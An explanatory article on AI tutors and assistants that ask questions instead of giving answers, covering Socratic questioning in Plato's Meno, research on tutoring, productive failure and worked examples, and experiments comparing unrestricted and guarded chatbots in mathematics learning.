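# AI assistants that ask questions instead of giving answers

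## Why an assistant might ask rather than answer

Most AI assistants answer requests directly. If a user asks a chatbot to solve an equation, it gives a solution, and if a user asks it to choose between two job offers, it usually recommends one. Some AI tutors, coaches and decision aids are designed to reply with a question instead, so that the user does at least part of the reasoning. Their designers hope that users will learn more or make better decisions, and will still be able to do the task without the assistant. Both the idea and the doubts about it long predate AI.

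A student might ask an assistant to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 for x. The assistant could answer directly, multiplying out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 and collecting the terms to get x = 17. The student would have a correct result within seconds and, if the reply included the steps, an example to study, but no one would know whether the student could have done any of those steps. If the assistant instead asked what the student gets on multiplying out the bracket, the student might write 3x − 4, having multiplied the x by 3 but not the 4. A follow-up question could let the student catch this mistake, because 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 leads to x = 9, and putting 9 into the original equation gives 15 on the left and 23 on the right.

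Asking questions takes minutes, while giving the answer takes seconds. Whether it helps also depends on the user. A student who has never learned about brackets cannot answer a question about them, and one who has already solved an equation and only wants to check the result has to sit through a lesson.

### The lesson in the *Meno*

Teachers call this approach Socratic questioning, a sequence of questions meant to lead a person to find, test or correct an answer through their own reasoning. It is named after the Athenian philosopher Socrates, and the best-known example is a geometry lesson in Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from about 385 BCE (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924).

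Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet and an area of 4 square feet. He asks an enslaved boy from Meno's household how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says that the sides must double too, to 4 feet. Socrates draws that square, the boy sees four copies of the original inside it, and they agree that its area is 16 square feet rather than 8. The right length must be between 2 and 4 feet, so the boy tries 3, but that gives an area of 9. When Socrates asks again, the boy says that he does not know.

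Socrates treats this admission as progress. Meno had complained earlier that Socrates' questions numbed him like the shock of a torpedo fish. Meno now concedes that the shock did the boy good, because he would never have looked for the answer while he thought he knew it.

Socrates himself then puts four of the original squares together into a 4-by-4 block and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a square of area 4 in half, so the tilted square is made of four halves of area 2 and has an area of 8. Its side is the diagonal of the original square. That length is about 2.83 feet, and no fraction gives it exactly, which may be why Socrates lets the boy point to the line if he would rather not give a number. In the Perseus digital library's text, Socrates insists that he is "merely asking him each time".

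Many readers have not believed Socrates. Bertrand Russell wrote in his history of philosophy that Socrates "has to ask leading questions which any judge would disallow" (quoted in Tomin 2016, *Bertrand Russell on the Theory of Recollection in Plato’s Phaedo and Meno*). The complaint fits the end of the lesson better than the beginning. At the end, Socrates draws the diagonal himself and asks whether it cuts each square in two, and the boy says yes. Earlier, though, the boy came up with both wrong guesses and did the multiplication that ruled them out. Vlastos (1965), in *Anamnesis in the Meno*, judged that part of the exchange to be, for practical purposes, a proof that neither length can be right. *Plato: Meno*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grants that Socrates ends up showing the boy the answer in the form of a question, but argues that the boy still works through the deduction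 and sees that the result follows from things he already believed.

In Plato's dialogue, Socrates says that the boy's new opinions have only been "stirred up in him, like a dream", and that the boy would need the same questions repeatedly, in varied forms, before he understood the matter properly. Modern evidence supports this. Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011), in *From ancient Greece to modern education*, put the dialogue to present-day adults and adolescents, and the vast majority made the same mistakes as the boy. Although they had followed every question, including the ones about the diagonal, and agreed to each step, almost half could not then double a square of a different size on their own.

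### Three sources of the design

Socratic teaching is the most obvious source for assistants that ask. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi, in *The Maieutic Machine*, describes two sides of it: the elenchus, a cross-examination that brings out contradictions in what someone claims, and maieutics, or midwifery, which helps a person's own ideas emerge. How the questioning feels to the person answering may depend on what the questioner already believes. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* contrasts the Socrates of the *Meno*, who holds a doctrine in reserve, with the Socrates of Plato's *Theaetetus*, who claims only a midwife's technique, and expects people to cooperate more with the midwife. An algebra tutor will resemble the Socrates of the *Meno*, because the equation has a solution and the tutor can compute it. Asking questions does not by itself make teaching Socratic. Sánchez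 (2026), in *Promise, Mimicry, and Surveillance*, an article on medical education, defines the method as a deliberate shift of intellectual agency from teacher to learner, and contrasts it with the hospital habit of asking trainees rapid closed questions in front of an audience to expose what they don't know.

A learner who is simply told what to do may be stuck when something changes. Marshall (2019) thinks that even leading questions are sometimes worth the risk. In *Socrates’ defensible devices in Plato’s Meno*, he describes writing out printing instructions for a friend in his sixties. They work until the printer defaults to double-sided pages, and then the friend is lost. A younger friend, who spent hours experimenting with computers while growing up, can fix whatever goes wrong. The example is persuasive, but the younger friend both found things out for herself and had much more practice,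 and the example doesn't separate the two.

In mathematics education, productive struggle means effort on a problem not yet mastered that improves later learning, as opposed to effort that only frustrates. Harding's *A Productive Math Struggle* takes the definition from Hiebert and Grouws (2007), who described students working to figure out something "not immediately apparent". Sengupta-Irving and Agarwal (2016) add that what the student is trying to figure out must be within reach, and most of the practical difficulty is in meeting that condition. Warshauer observed teachers responding to students in difficulty, and judged how productive each struggle was partly by whether the teacher kept the task demanding and built on the student's own thinking. This kind of help is called scaffolding, which is temporary support, such as a hint or a smaller sub-question, that lets learners do a step they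 could not yet do alone. Experiments on "productive failure" go further and have students attempt problems before anyone teaches them the method.

In counselling, by contrast, the questioner has no answer key. In client-centred counselling, which the psychologist Carl Rogers founded, the counsellor offers empathy and acceptance and leaves the conclusions to the client. Borbély-Pecze and McCarthy (2026), in *Boundaries and Bridges*, see a Socratic logic in this, and a more explicit one in cognitive behavioural therapy, where the therapist's questions get clients to test their beliefs against evidence. They also point out that whoever asks the questions keeps considerable control over the pace of the conversation and over what counts as a valid insight, even when the style is non-directive. This applies to software at least as much as to people.

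### What "autonomy" can mean

People who defend asking often say that it protects autonomy, a person's capacity and freedom to form their own judgements and direct their own choices. In discussions of AI assistants the word covers at least three things:

- being able to do the task alone, with no assistant at hand
- forming one's own judgement, so that the conclusion rests on reasons one has actually weighed
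- choosing what kind of help to get, including a plain answer

Rossi makes part of this distinction when she separates control over whether and how to use an AI system from the deeper capacity to reflect, weigh alternatives and revise one's views. A single question can support one and undermine the other. A tutor that refuses to solve an equation may improve the student's algebra but override the student's decision to finish the homework and go to bed. Conversely, a user facing a career decision may freely choose a coaching assistant and enjoy being questioned, yet reach the conclusion its questions steered them toward. Rossi warns that this steering is hard to notice because a question seems less directive than a statement. A direct answer, given on request, respects the user's choice of help even if it leaves them no more capable.

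After the geometry lesson, Socrates wants to go back to asking what virtue is, but Meno would rather hear Socrates' view on whether it can be taught. Socrates complains that Meno is too fond of his liberty, then gives in: "I will yield to your request—what else am I to do?" If an assistant refuses to yield when a user wants an answer, the question of whether it is being paternalistic arises most sharply with moral and personal choices.

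### Eliciting and clarifying

Assistants also ask questions when they lack information. If the student had typed the equation without brackets, the assistant might ask a clarifying question, such as whether the 3 multiplies the 4 as well. The reply helps the assistant give a better answer, but the assistant still does the algebra. An eliciting question, such as what the student gets on multiplying out, is meant to make the student reason. An assistant can ask many clarifying questions and still do all the working out itself.

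A question's wording does not always show which kind it is. In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) recruited 80 adults online and asked them to consider whether professional success or work-life balance mattered more for their next five years. One group wrote alone in a text box, as in a diary. The others talked to a chatbot that asked what the researchers called clarifying questions, gave advice, or combined advice with questions ("informed inquiry"). The first chatbot asked, for example, which values mattered most to the user at that moment. That question seems to invite reflection, yet some users found the chatbot's questions hard to answer and felt that they led nowhere.

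Raters who did not know which group each transcript came from counted the reasons and strategies in it. The informed-inquiry group produced significantly more than any other group. People who got only questions did not differ detectably from people who wrote on their own, although with about 20 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. People who got only advice did no better, so the extra reasoning in the informed-inquiry group was probably not just users repeating the chatbot's ideas. People seem to need something to reason with as well as a prompt to reason. Participants' own ratings of how deeply they had thought did not differ between groups, and Park and colleagues did not test whether anyone made a better decision.

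### How studies measure success

Counting reasons in a transcript measures assisted performance, which is how well people do while the assistant is there. Independent performance is how well they do once it is gone, and transfer is how well they apply what they learned to problems unlike those they practised. Assisted performance can be a very misleading measure of learning, since a student who copies every solution will score full marks. Judgements of the dialogue are an even weaker measure. Sánchez describes a "mimicry trap", in which evaluators take fluent, Socratic-sounding questions and satisfied users as evidence of learning.

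Students can follow Socrates' geometry lesson to the end without being able to solve the problem on their own. Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman (2017), in *Producing or reproducing reasoning?*, turned the lesson into a 40-minute class with 23 questions for 41 teenagers at a science camp in Patagonia, who wrote down their answers individually. By the end, 78% could answer the last question, the point where Socrates stopped. When then asked to double a square without guidance, 57% of those who had followed the lesson to the end succeeded. Those who succeeded also solved 63% of a set of new problems that required the diagonal, such as halving a square, compared with 17% for classmates who had failed to double the square and 11% for a control class that never had the lesson. The three groups did not differ significantly on area problems that did not need the diagonal. So about half the class learned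 an idea they could use on other problems, and the rest did roughly as well as they would have without the lesson.

Larger trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the SD, which lets them compare results across tests with different scales. If students with a tutor average 64 points, students without one average 60, and the SD is 16, the effect is 4/16, or 0.25 SD. An effect of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

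A tutor's measured effect depends on whose scores go into the average. Suppose a school offers a tutor to 1,000 students, 200 of them use it and gain 0.25 SD, and the other 800 gain nothing. The intention-to-treat effect, which averages over everyone offered the tutor, is 0.05 SD. Reporting only the users' gain would give a larger but less trustworthy number, because students who choose to log in tend to differ from those who don't. Similarly, the 57% in the Patagonian result leaves out nine teenagers who could not answer the lesson's final question. If they count as failures, which fits their scores on the later problems, the share who learned to double a square falls to about 44%.

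Even a careful average only describes the comparison the researchers made. None of the teenagers in the control class could double the square, so the lesson clearly taught something to those who succeeded. But the control class had spent its 40 minutes on an unrelated quiet activity, so the experiment doesn't show whether a teacher who simply drew the diagonal and explained it would have taught more students or fewer.

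## Asking and telling in tutoring before language models

Before chatbots existed, researchers compared asking students questions with giving them a good explanation of the same material many times, using both human tutors and early tutoring software. The two methods often worked about equally well. In some conditions one worked clearly better, and psychologists have argued for decades about what those conditions are.

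### Tutoring without explanations

Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from human tutoring*, first let tutors teach however they liked. They recruited 11 university students who knew some physiology but had never tutored, and gave each an eighth-grader to teach and an 86-sentence passage about the heart and circulation. The tutors mostly lectured. In sessions averaging 1.8 hours, they made 621 statements each, compared with 206 for their students, and 327 of the tutors' statements were explanations.

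A week later each tutor taught a different eighth-grader. This time Chi and colleagues told them to hold back explanations and feedback and instead prompt the student with questions like "Could you explain or put this in your own words?" Explanations fell from 327 per session to 7, and feedback from 94 statements to 44. The students now made 375 statements, and the sessions took no longer than before.

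The two groups then did about equally well on a 70-question test. On questions that the passage answered outright, the students who had heard explanations got 64% right and the prompted students 65%. On the hardest questions about how the circulation works, the scores were 35% and 33%. The largest gap was on everyday health questions, such as why people feel dizzy when they stand up suddenly, where the prompted students led by 41% to 31%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 11 students in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant. Chi and colleagues also didn't assign students to the groups at random, and the tutors had already had a session of practice by the second round.

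The explanations helped students with the material they covered. Nine of the 11 tutors happened to give away the answers to some test questions, worth a total of 169 points. The students they explained things to earned 127 of those points, while the students they only prompted earned 75. Since the groups' averages were so close, the prompted students must have made up the difference on questions that no one had answered for them.

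The students in the second group still had some explanations, because the passage was in front of them. They read aloud from it far more often than the first group had, and how much they learned depended heavily on how well they could read. The correlation between their reading ability and their scores was between 0.65 and 0.86, depending on the type of question, while the first group showed no reliable correlation. The tutors also found it hard to ask completely open questions, and nearly three-quarters of their prompts carried some content, such as a hint or a leading question. Chi and colleagues had in effect compared two ways of helping someone through a text, and the one built on questions relied on the student being able to read it.

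Rosé, Moore and VanLehn (2001), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Socratic versus Didactic Tutoring*, compared the two styles more directly by having one tutor teach basic electricity in both. The students who got Socratic tutoring learned slightly more, but the study had only 20 students and the difference was not reliable.

### Dialogue against text with the same content

Human tutors say things that textbooks leave out, so tutored students may do better simply because they get more information. VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007), in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?*, tried to rule this out in seven experiments on physics. They expected human tutors to do best, reading to do worst and their two tutoring programs to fall in between.

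In most of the experiments, students began by answering a question in writing. For one question, they had to say which vehicle is subject to the greater force when a light car and a massive truck collide head-on, and which changes its motion more. (The forces are equal, and the car's motion changes more because it has less mass.) Some students then discussed their answer with a tutor, either a person or a program. If a student thought that the car exerted no force on the truck, one of the programs would ask whether the car could dent it. Other students instead read short lessons that the researchers had made by turning that program's questions and their correct answers into prose. Everyone then revised or completed their answer and read a model answer.

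The results depended on who was learning and from what:

| Experiment | Students | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | had studied college physics | written for their level | dialogue and text tied |
| 2 | had studied college physics | textbook extracts, with no writing task | a tutoring program beat the textbook by 1.02 SD |
| 4 | no college physics | written for students who had it | human tutors beat text by 0.80 SD typing and 1.64 SD speaking |
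| 5 | no college physics | a shorter version of the same | tied overall; among the weaker half, human tutors beat text by 0.69 SD |
| 6 and 7 | no college physics | rewritten for beginners | dialogue and text tied, apart from one small advantage for one program |

In the first experiment, students who read the lessons worked for about an hour, those with a human tutor for two hours, not counting time spent waiting for the tutor to type, and those with the programs for nearly three. All of them learned about the same amount, so for students who could follow the text, the questions took more time without measurably improving test results.

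Dialogue helped when the text was too hard. VanLehn and colleagues explain this with the zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what learners can manage with help but not yet alone. Physics students could follow the lessons unaided, but beginners got lost, and a tutor could find out where. When the researchers rewrote the material for beginners, the advantage of dialogue nearly disappeared.

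The 1.64 SD figure is enormous but should be treated with caution, because it comes from 14 students who spoke with a single human tutor and spent about twice as long on the material as the readers did. Three other students dropped out of the tutored group, while none of the readers dropped out. The tutor may also have supplied background that the text took for granted, such as how to treat horizontal and vertical motion separately, in which case the two groups did not receive the same content. The programs had no comparable success. In the fifth experiment, the weaker beginners did not learn reliably more from either program than from the text, although they did from a human tutor. The programs could recognise expected phrases and roughly match the meaning of an answer, but they often failed to detect when a student had said something correct.

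Earlier research had suggested another explanation for the ties. VanLehn and colleagues reviewed it and found that tutoring usually beat reading or listening alone, but usually didn't beat reading or listening combined with solving problems or answering questions. This suggested that students need to produce something, and that a tutor is only one way to make them do it. The second experiment fits this explanation, since students who only read the textbook learned no more than students who got no instruction. But in the sixth, students who only read the specially written lessons did as well as everyone else. The quality of the text may have mattered more than whether students had to write.

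### Attempting first, learning the method afterwards

A question can also prepare someone to learn from the explanation that follows. VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003), in *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, analysed about 125 hours of dialogue between expert tutors and physics students. Students seldom learned from an explanation unless they had reached an impasse first, for instance by getting stuck or noticing an error. Once they had, explanations sometimes helped. (A 2026 experiment with 400 adults puts its questions at a similar moment, after each mistake.)

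Productive failure is a teaching method that deliberately gets a whole class stuck. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) divides it into two phases. In the first, students attempt a problem that requires a concept they haven't been taught, and they nearly always fail to find the standard solution. In the second, the teacher explains the concept and relates it to their attempts. The first phase is meant to make students use what they already know and see where it falls short, so that they can understand what each part of the standard method is for.

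Manu Kapur, who developed the approach, tested it in a 2012 study with 133 ninth-graders in Singapore who had not yet learned about standard deviation. He gave them the goals that three fictional footballers had scored in each of 20 seasons and asked them for a formula to show which player was the most consistent. All three players average 14 goals a season, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19, so students can't distinguish them by average or range. The players differ in how their other seasons are spread around the average, with standard deviations of about 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 goals.

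The students worked for 40 minutes without guidance. Each group came up with about six solutions on average, using methods such as averages and graphs, but no group found the standard formula or any other that worked consistently. The teacher then compared their solutions, worked through the correct method and set practice problems. In the other classes, the same teacher first explained the method with worked examples, and students then applied it to the footballers. Both versions took four 50-minute periods.

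On a test the next day, the two groups were about equally good at calculating a standard deviation. The students who had attempted the problem first were better at explaining why the formula has the form it does, and at applying what they had learned to a new topic, making scores from different scales comparable. These gains may not be due only to the order of teaching. Those students also heard their teacher discuss their attempts, which may have helped in itself, and Kapur compared whole classes rather than assigning individual students at random.

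Many other experiments have found similar results. Kapur and Roll summarise a 2021 meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Kapur, which pooled 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Attempting problems before instruction improved conceptual understanding and transfer by an average of 0.36 SD over the reverse order, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. Designs that followed Kapur's principles closely did better, with effects of up to 0.58 SD. Attempting problems first did not improve students' ability to carry out procedures, such as manipulating algebraic expressions. Results were also better from secondary school onwards, and for children in second to fifth grade, teaching first worked better on average. Kapur has an obvious stake in the method, but these limits make the overall result more believable, since they are roughly what one would expect if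 students need some relevant knowledge to make a useful attempt.

None of this supports withholding an answer permanently. Students in both versions of the Singapore experiment saw the full solution. Kapur and Roll describe their method as delaying information, and insist that the initial struggle is effective when direct instruction follows it. A tutor that only asks questions, and lets the conversation end with the student still stuck, reproduces only the first 40 minutes of Kapur's 200-minute lesson plan.

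### The case for telling beginners

Other psychologists think that beginners should usually be shown the method first. The best-known statement of this view is *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), by Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark. Their argument starts with working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about. It can handle only a few new items at a time and loses them within seconds unless the person rehearses them. These limits matter much less for knowledge already in long-term memory, because a person can recall a whole familiar procedure as a single item.

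Someone who knows algebra sees 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 and thinks "multiply out, collect terms". A beginner has to keep track of the equation, the aim of getting x alone, a half-remembered rule about brackets, the minus sign and whatever they have tried so far. Searching for the next step uses up the limited capacity they need to notice and remember how the method works. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark define learning as a change in long-term memory, and point out that people can search for a solution for a long time without this happening. They may even find the right answer by chance and be no better prepared for the next problem.

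A worked example removes the search for a solution, so the beginner can look at 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, see where the 12 came from and spend the remaining effort on understanding why. In experiments that Sweller and Graham Cooper published in 1985, students who studied worked algebra examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had spent the time solving equivalent problems themselves. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark also reject the idea that people understand something better when they discover it themselves. They cite an experiment by David Klahr and Milena Nigam in which far more children learned to design a fair scientific test from direct teaching than from exploring alone. The few who worked it out alone were no better at applying it afterwards than those who had been taught.

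They also argue that investigating open questions, as scientists do, may be a poor way for students to learn science. Scientists can work this way because they already have a great deal of knowledge that students are still acquiring.

This is a strong argument against leaving beginners to find their own way, but it applies to some kinds of questions more than others. A tutor who asks only "What do you think we should do?" leaves the whole search to the student, while one who asks "What is 3 times −4?" has already chosen the step and leaves only the multiplication. Questions of the second kind are scaffolding and can take up less working memory than a long explanation.

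The theory also predicts that worked examples stop helping as people learn. Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues found this with trade apprentices learning to program electrical circuits. Worked examples were better at first, but the advantage disappeared as the apprentices gained experience, and eventually solving problems was better. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already knows a method gains little from reading it again, and has to spend effort matching the explanation to what they would have done anyway.

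Supporters of this theory have tested productive failure too. *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction* reports two randomised experiments in which Year 5 pupils learned to calculate the energy efficiency of lights. In the first, with 64 pupils, those taught before trying problems did better on similar problems, but the order made no difference to transfer. In the second, the material had more parts that pupils had to consider together, and those taught first did better on both similar problems and transfer. Fyfe, DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson (2014), in *An alternative time for telling*, also identified conditions in which it helps to explain a mathematical concept before children attempt problems. The guide *Teaching Discipline-Based Problem Solving* describes both orders as having a strong evidence base.

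The two sides disagree less than they seem to, partly because they tend to study different tasks. A 14-year-old has some idea of what a consistent footballer is, and can tell whether a proposed formula gives a silly result. Ten-year-olds calculating energy efficiency have much less knowledge to draw on. The tests also differ. Gains from productive failure appear in explanation and transfer, while worked examples have done best on problems like those students have just seen.

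How much a tutor asks is separate from how much help a student gets. VanLehn and colleagues found that beginners gained the most from a human tutor's dialogue, which seems to weaken the case for telling. But the text in those experiments was far above the beginners' level, and the dialogue gave them more help than the text did, because the tutor could simplify, fill gaps and explain when a question failed.

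### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven worked on Cognitive Tutors, software that follows a student's work in algebra or geometry step by step, and had to decide what it should reveal and when. Their paper *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors* (2007) discusses help rather than questions, and describes the tradeoff between giving information and withholding it. Giving it saves time and prevents errors, but students may read it without thinking and get no practice in recalling or working out the step. Withholding it gives them that practice and shows the tutor what they know, but leaves some of them stuck.

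Koedinger, Philip Pavlik and colleagues later wrote the trade-off as a ratio of expected learning to expected time. If *p* is the chance that a student answers a question correctly, then

learning per minute = (*p* × benefit of success + (1 − *p*) × benefit of failure) ÷ (*p* × time for success + (1 − *p*) × time for failure)

Some invented numbers show when a tutor should ask and when to tell. Suppose a student who answers a question correctly learns 3 units in one minute, while a student who gets it wrong learns 1 unit in three minutes, including the time to sort out the confusion. Telling the student the answer teaches 1 unit a minute. If the student has an 80% chance of answering correctly, asking yields an average of 2.6 units in 1.4 minutes, or about 1.9 a minute, so the tutor should ask. If the chance is 20%, asking yields only about 0.5 a minute, so the tutor should tell. At 50%,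 asking and telling yield the same amount per minute.

A tutor following this rule would explain new and complicated steps to beginners and ask more questions as they improve, as the expertise reversal effect also suggests. It would not ask for facts that no one can work out by reasoning, such as the name of a force or a convention of notation.

The dispute over productive failure is also about a value in the formula, namely how much a student learns from a failed attempt. If a failed attempt and the explanation after it are together worth 3 units instead of 1, asking yields about 1.2 units a minute even when the student has only a 20% chance of success. Kapur's results suggest that failure can be worth this much when students have relevant ideas to try and a teacher then builds on them. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark would expect it to be worth little for a beginner with nothing to draw on.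 If no explanation follows, a failed attempt may be worth nothing.

No one knows the numbers in advance. Koedinger and Aleven acknowledged that existing theories were too imprecise to predict how much help is best in a particular case, which is why they call it a dilemma. The chance of success varies by student and step, and human tutors are often poor judges of it. The tutors Chi and colleagues observed started explaining before students had shown any sign of needing it.

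The Cognitive Tutors used a compromise between asking and telling. Students attempted each step, the software marked errors, and anyone who was stuck could ask for a series of increasingly specific hints. The last hint usually gave the answer, so that no one stayed stuck. Many students soon found they could click through the earlier hints without reading them and copy the last one.

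## A Turkish high school, with free answers against guarded hints

Students using an ordinary chatbot can ask for the answer without clicking through hints first. In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested how this affects learning at a large high school in Turkey. Their paper, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), compares a chatbot that gave answers freely with one that had guardrails, which are instructions or software checks that stop a tutor from giving away the solution.

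Nearly 1,000 students from about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 took part. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems, and finally sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

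Only the practice period differed between groups. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group had laptops with "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model and window but a much longer prompt. The school assigns students to its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of the three conditions for all four sessions. Their main analysis covers 839 students and leaves out the honours classes, where places are not random.

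### The two prompts

The prompt for GPT Base is a few lines long. The researchers pasted in the problem and told GPT-4 to help the student through it and to follow the student's instructions carefully. A student who asked for the answer would usually get one.

For GPT Tutor, teachers also wrote out the solution to each problem and the mistakes they expected. One 11th-grade problem asks for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The given line has a slope of 2/3, so the new line is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The prompt contained these steps and a warning that some students would think the slope was 2, the number in front of x. GPT-4 was instructed to respond to that mistake by pointing out that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope, and to ask students who had not started what they knew about the slopes of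 parallel lines.

The rest of the prompt applied to every problem. GPT-4 had to ask students to show their work and say where they were stuck, and was not allowed to help until they did. It had to reveal as little as possible at first and more if the student still struggled, but never the full solution. It could explain why a step was wrong, give the next step as a hint, and confirm a correct answer. GPT Tutor therefore combined Socratic questioning with hints, explanations and marking, and the experiment tested them all together. All the guardrails were in the prompt, with no separate check on what the model wrote.

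### Better practice, but no better exam

Bastani and colleagues adjusted the scores for students' previous grades and for differences between teachers, graders and sessions. On that basis the averages were:

| Group | Practice, with any help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

In practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, a loss of 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.19 SD. In a simpler, unadjusted comparison that the researchers had registered in advance, the loss was 3.5 points.

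Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well on the exam as those who had worked from their notes. Their estimated score was 0.4 points lower, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a gain of more than about 0.08 SD is unlikely. The guardrails prevented harm, but there is no sign that GPT Tutor taught students anything extra. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against reading the result as a learning gain, which is easy to do if one compares the two chatbots only with each other. Switching to GPT Tutor might raise exam scores by several points at a school where students already paste their homework into a chatbot, but it would probably make no difference where they work from books.

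Students with GPT Tutor scored 65% on the practice problems, then 32% on very similar exam problems without help, all within the same 90 minutes. Both chatbots narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but not on the exam.

### Why free answers did harm

Students mostly used GPT Base to get solutions. In each session, the two most common opening messages were the text of the problem with nothing added and a request for the answer. Students with GPT Tutor wrote more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with the chatbot. By the fourth session, their most common opening message was an attempted answer.

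GPT Base was also often wrong. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. They found no evidence that students did especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning, as they should have if it had harmed them by teaching bad methods. GPT-4's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students who were following the solution should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Both results suggest that students were copying without reading closely, and so missed the practice that the control group got.

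This analysis helps explain the harm from GPT Base, but not which part of GPT Tutor prevented it. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions and notes. To separate the effects of these two features, the researchers would have needed a chatbot that gave out the teachers' solutions on request, and another that withheld answers without having seen the solutions. The two features may also depend on each other, since a model that gets half the problems wrong cannot reliably tell students whether their steps are right.

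Students misjudged how the AI had affected their performance. In a survey after each exam, those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse than the control group. Those who had used GPT Tutor rated the practice as more useful and wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. They were also willing to give up nearly four more minutes of exam time than the control group in exchange for AI help. Even high-achieving students were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the online magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work.

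### When the free answers are correct

The GPT-4 of 2023 is out of date, and current models seldom get school mathematics wrong. If wrong answers caused the problem in Turkey, the problem should have largely disappeared by now. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came close to testing one of the chatbots missing from the Turkish experiment. They used GPT-5, put the correct solution to every problem in its prompt, and let it give the solution to anyone who asked.

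Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults online for three randomised experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, with or without the assistant in a sidebar. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group. Because there was no penalty for a wrong answer, the researchers treat skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

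The first experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying, a serious flaw that the researchers themselves point out. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with the assistant, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with a short test before the assistant appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant. The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points and could have been due to chance.

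A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found larger differences again. People who had been given the assistant answered 76% of the final questions correctly, against 89% in the control group, and skipped 8%, against 1%. The evidence that the assistant lowered independent performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made people give up. Participants received a flat payment however well they did, and skipping a fractions problem in an online survey may be weak evidence of whether a student would give up on a course.

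The result still helps explain the Turkish puzzle. Free answers lowered later performance even when they were correct, so teachers' solutions alone might not have protected the students who used GPT Base. In the fraction experiments, anyone who submitted a wrong answer also saw the correct solution. The control group, working without the assistant, attempted each problem and learned from their mistakes, while people who copied from the assistant had few mistakes to learn from.

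At the end of the second experiment, participants with the assistant reported how they had used it:

| Main use of the assistant | Share of the AI group | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group (no assistant) | – | 77% | 7% |

The decline was concentrated among people who had asked for answers. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison can't show whether asking for hints would have protected them. The groups had similar scores on the screening test, but that test had only three easy problems, and the groups seem to have differed from the start. In the table, people who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%, although both had done the same work. Only 37 people ignored the assistant, but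 it can hardly have caused the difference. They were probably better at fractions or more determined, and the same may be true of people who chose hints. Even so, the people who chose hints did no better than the control group, much like the students with GPT Tutor.

### Where ordinary AI helped

Unrestricted AI does not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay on the topic. All had a short introductory text and could search the web. Half could also use AI, including a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o with no guardrails, and about 70% of those students did.

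Students who were allowed AI then scored 7.2 points higher on a test without it, a gain of 0.28 SD. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 SD, and wrote better essays unaided. These are intention-to-treat effects. The first test is less trustworthy than the second because students in the AI group broke the rules more often during it, such as by looking up answers. In a July version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes estimated that cheating could explain up to about a third of the immediate gain. No student reported cheating on the second test.

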